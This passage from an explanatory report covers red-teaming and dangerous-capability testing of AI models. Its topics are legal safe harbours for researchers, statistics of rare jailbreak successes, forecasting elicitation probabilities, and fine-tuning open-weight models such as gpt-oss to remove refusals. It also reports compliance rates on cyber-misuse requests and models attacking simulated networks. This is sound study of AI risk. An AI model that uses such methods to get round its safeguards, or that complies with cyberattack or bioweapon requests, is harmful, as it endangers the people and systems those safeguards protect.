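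Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, even if their findings embarrassed the company. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, the Federation of American Scientists reports.

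Legal protection for people who test AI models is still patchy in the United States. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. But that policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs schemes in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). It may not cover someone who asks a chatbot for weapons advice to test its capabilities, because that person is not obviously looking for a security flaw.

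Copyright law is another obstacle, because it bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. The government considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it rejected one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some research techniques may still bring liability under this law or anti-hacking laws. For the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' first comments, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

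*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which are now law, and found that none includes a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a model. The report is about people who use a model to test other systems rather than people who test the model itself. But Disclose.io infers that a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks gives companies one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests, and those refusals would affect both groups.

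The main progress has been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. Johnson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of such work. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides when to commission them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects only the steps "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That rule is reasonable for security holes, which one demonstration can prove, but a capability test may need hundreds of answers.

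A safe harbour would remove the threat of a ban or a lawsuit but not the model's refusals, so it would help researchers test the safeguards much more than the model's capability.

### What a thousand failures can rule out

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and gets no useful help. If each request independently had the same chance p of success, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

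(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000

The same shortcut works for any large number of attempts. If none succeed, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of attempts. A limit of 3 in 1,000 still allows up to 3,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular chatbot can receive a million requests quickly. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the researcher would need about three million attempts without a success.

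The 3,000 is not a forecast. The true number may be zero, and the test cannot distinguish zero from 3,000.

Even this limit depends on assumptions that real tests often break. A researcher who sends each of 20 requests 50 times has made 1,000 attempts but tested only 20 requests. If the filter always catches those 20, repeating them gives no information about other requests. With a sample of 20, a clean result is still consistent with as many as 14% of such requests getting through. The calculation also assumes that the product didn't change during the test and that attackers send the same kinds of requests as the tester. An attacker who learns from each refusal may get through much more often.

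### Forecasting rare successes

A tester can learn more from each request by measuring the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work at Anthropic, calls this the elicitation probability. A request that the model has refused every time so far may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour.

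Most of the danger comes from the few requests most likely to produce a harmful response, and a larger set of requests will usually contain a more effective one. The researchers found that if the highest probability of a harmful response in a set is written as 10 to a negative power, the size of the exponent shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the best of 1,000 works once in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent has halved from −4 to −2. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 will work once in 10 tries (10⁻¹), and the best of 100,000 about once in 3 (10⁻⁰·⁵). A tester who had sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no successes.

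Jones and colleagues tested the method on two now-obsolete Claude models and on their base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants. They had another model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They then made forecasts from small samples of these requests and compared them with the results for much larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

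The forecasts can be off by a factor of ten, so a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, though that is still more useful than a count of zero. They also depend on the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so an unlucky sample can skew them. For most of the experiments, the researchers measured how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which doesn't show whether a complete answer would work. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt.

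A developer can read the probabilities this method uses directly from the model, but an outside researcher with an ordinary account usually can't. The researcher would have to estimate them by sending each request thousands of times, which would probably get the account banned.

Attackers who use a hosted model run the same risk, but an attacker with a downloaded model can keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

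### Models that users can change

A test of an open-weight model with its refusals in place covers only the version that the developer published. Users can remove the refusals, as other developers had already done with the Llama-2 model used in the 2023 hackathon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, notes that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

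Testing before release is much more important for open-weight models. A company can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a later test finds a problem, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate what people will do with it for as long as copies exist.

Further training can make a test out of date within months. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking skills before the weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well below the best closed models at hacking. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more computing spent on the later stages of training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real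 software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, up from 33.3% for K3.

Few users could afford that much training, but Moonshot promised to publish the improved weights by 4 November. Anyone who had used the July assessment to judge what could be done with K3's weights would have been badly wrong by the autumn. Better tools can also raise a model's performance, and people can combine several models on one task, which a test of a single model does not cover.

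Outside testers benefit from open weights. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests the firm ran on its own copy of K3. A researcher with such a copy can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, without having to work around a filter or risk losing an account.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers of open-weight models had usually assessed the danger by reporting how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would modify the model first. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

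The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate almost to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then used reinforcement learning to make two specialized versions. They trained one in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and the other in hacking.

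The training greatly raised some biology scores. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it always refused them, while the altered version beat the expert benchmark of about 20%. But the altered version still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

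Hacking was different because the original model had never refused the test tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose too little to rule out chance. Without hints, it completed none of five simulated network attacks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

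According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

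To answer the first question, the researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. In separate tests by SecureBio, the two performed about equally well on average.

This was good evidence in August 2025, because few attackers had training methods as effective as OpenAI's. But like Redwood Research's upper bound, it goes out of date as attackers' methods improve, while the released weights stay available. Wallace and colleagues also say they may have missed some capability even then, because their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they did not try to add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had kept out of the original training.

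Wallace and colleagues attribute the small improvement in hacking partly to the extensive general training gpt-oss had already received. Kimi K3 improved greatly with more training, although Moonshot trained it in hundreds of fields, not just hacking. A modest attempt at worst-case training may therefore be weak evidence about a model whose developer stopped training early.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training

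If users can remove refusals, a developer may prefer to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of the text it used to train gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology-related datasets.

Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of halving the biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology. This is not very surprising, since a model can probably learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain. The researchers also found the result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker might gain just as little by training gpt-oss on extra biology text.

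Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting software flaws, while the version meant for release solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the share of unsolved tasks, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

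The effect may have been small because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot was trying to make the model better at programming. Removing material might work better where the danger comes from specific facts. Relatedly, Wallace and colleagues say that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning.

Moonshot's comparison also suggests that an attacker with data and computing power similar to Moonshot's might regain most of the missing 9.5 points by training the released model on cyberattack material. Few people could do this as thoroughly as Moonshot, but anyone who did would need to do it only once and could then share the trained model.

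### Compliance of current open-weight models

Much of the recent public evidence about open-weight models measures how often they comply with harmful requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of six models that Scale AI ran in September. The 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse covered eight kinds of attack skill and 20 ways of trying to persuade a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave such a response to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model did so for fewer than 16%, and the best two for fewer than 1%.

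These figures measure how often the models complied with requests, not how capable they are. Each test consisted of one request and one response, and the judge did not run any code to see whether it worked, so a specific but useless answer could still count as compliance. The open-weight model's 44% compliance rate applies only to people who download the model and leave it unmodified. A user could raise that rate by removing the remaining refusals.

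The assessment of Kimi K3 shows why the two measures need to stay separate. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network, so an ordinary user would have access to its full ability. But when tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the American models with their filters and similar protections switched off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help from them.

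A less capable model can still be dangerous. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack similar real systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a foothold in the network. Repeated attempts would not cost much. At prices AISI quoted for earlier models, a full-length attempt at that network cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

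### Measuring risk against what already exists

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing resources. They say that if an equally capable model is available to download, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Oathout and colleagues argue similarly that when a closed model refuses to explain a common security tool, a defender loses help while an attacker turns to a more permissive model.

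Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little after releasing the weights. They concluded that the model might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They had not given the rival open-weight models the same worst-case training, so those models' scores probably understated their danger, which would make the capability added by gpt-oss even smaller.

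The choice of comparison can also make a release look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get from the public product with a jailbreak. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers could not get that much help from it, and an open model of equal ability would have added to what they could do. Comparing with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because anyone could already use those without safeguards.

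A bigger problem is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the best one available. Each release adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging absolute risk as well, so that small increases don't add up to a dangerous level without anyone objecting.

The hacking scores from 2026 show how quickly this can happen. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on its test of exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, which added nothing beyond V4.1-Flash but was almost 48 points higher than the score of K3, released three months earlier. Both comparisons are correct, but a developer that wants to publish its model's weights has an obvious reason to prefer the one with V4.1-Flash.

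Marginal risk is a fair way to judge how much one company has added to the danger, but the total danger to a hospital or a government depends on everything attackers can use. To assess that total, testers need an absolute threshold, or at least a baseline that they fix at a particular date and don't update when a competitor publishes a model.

Tests of unrestricted closed models can show defenders roughly what attackers may soon be able to download. AISI found that the two open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI did not expect its measurement to predict how quickly open models would match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026.
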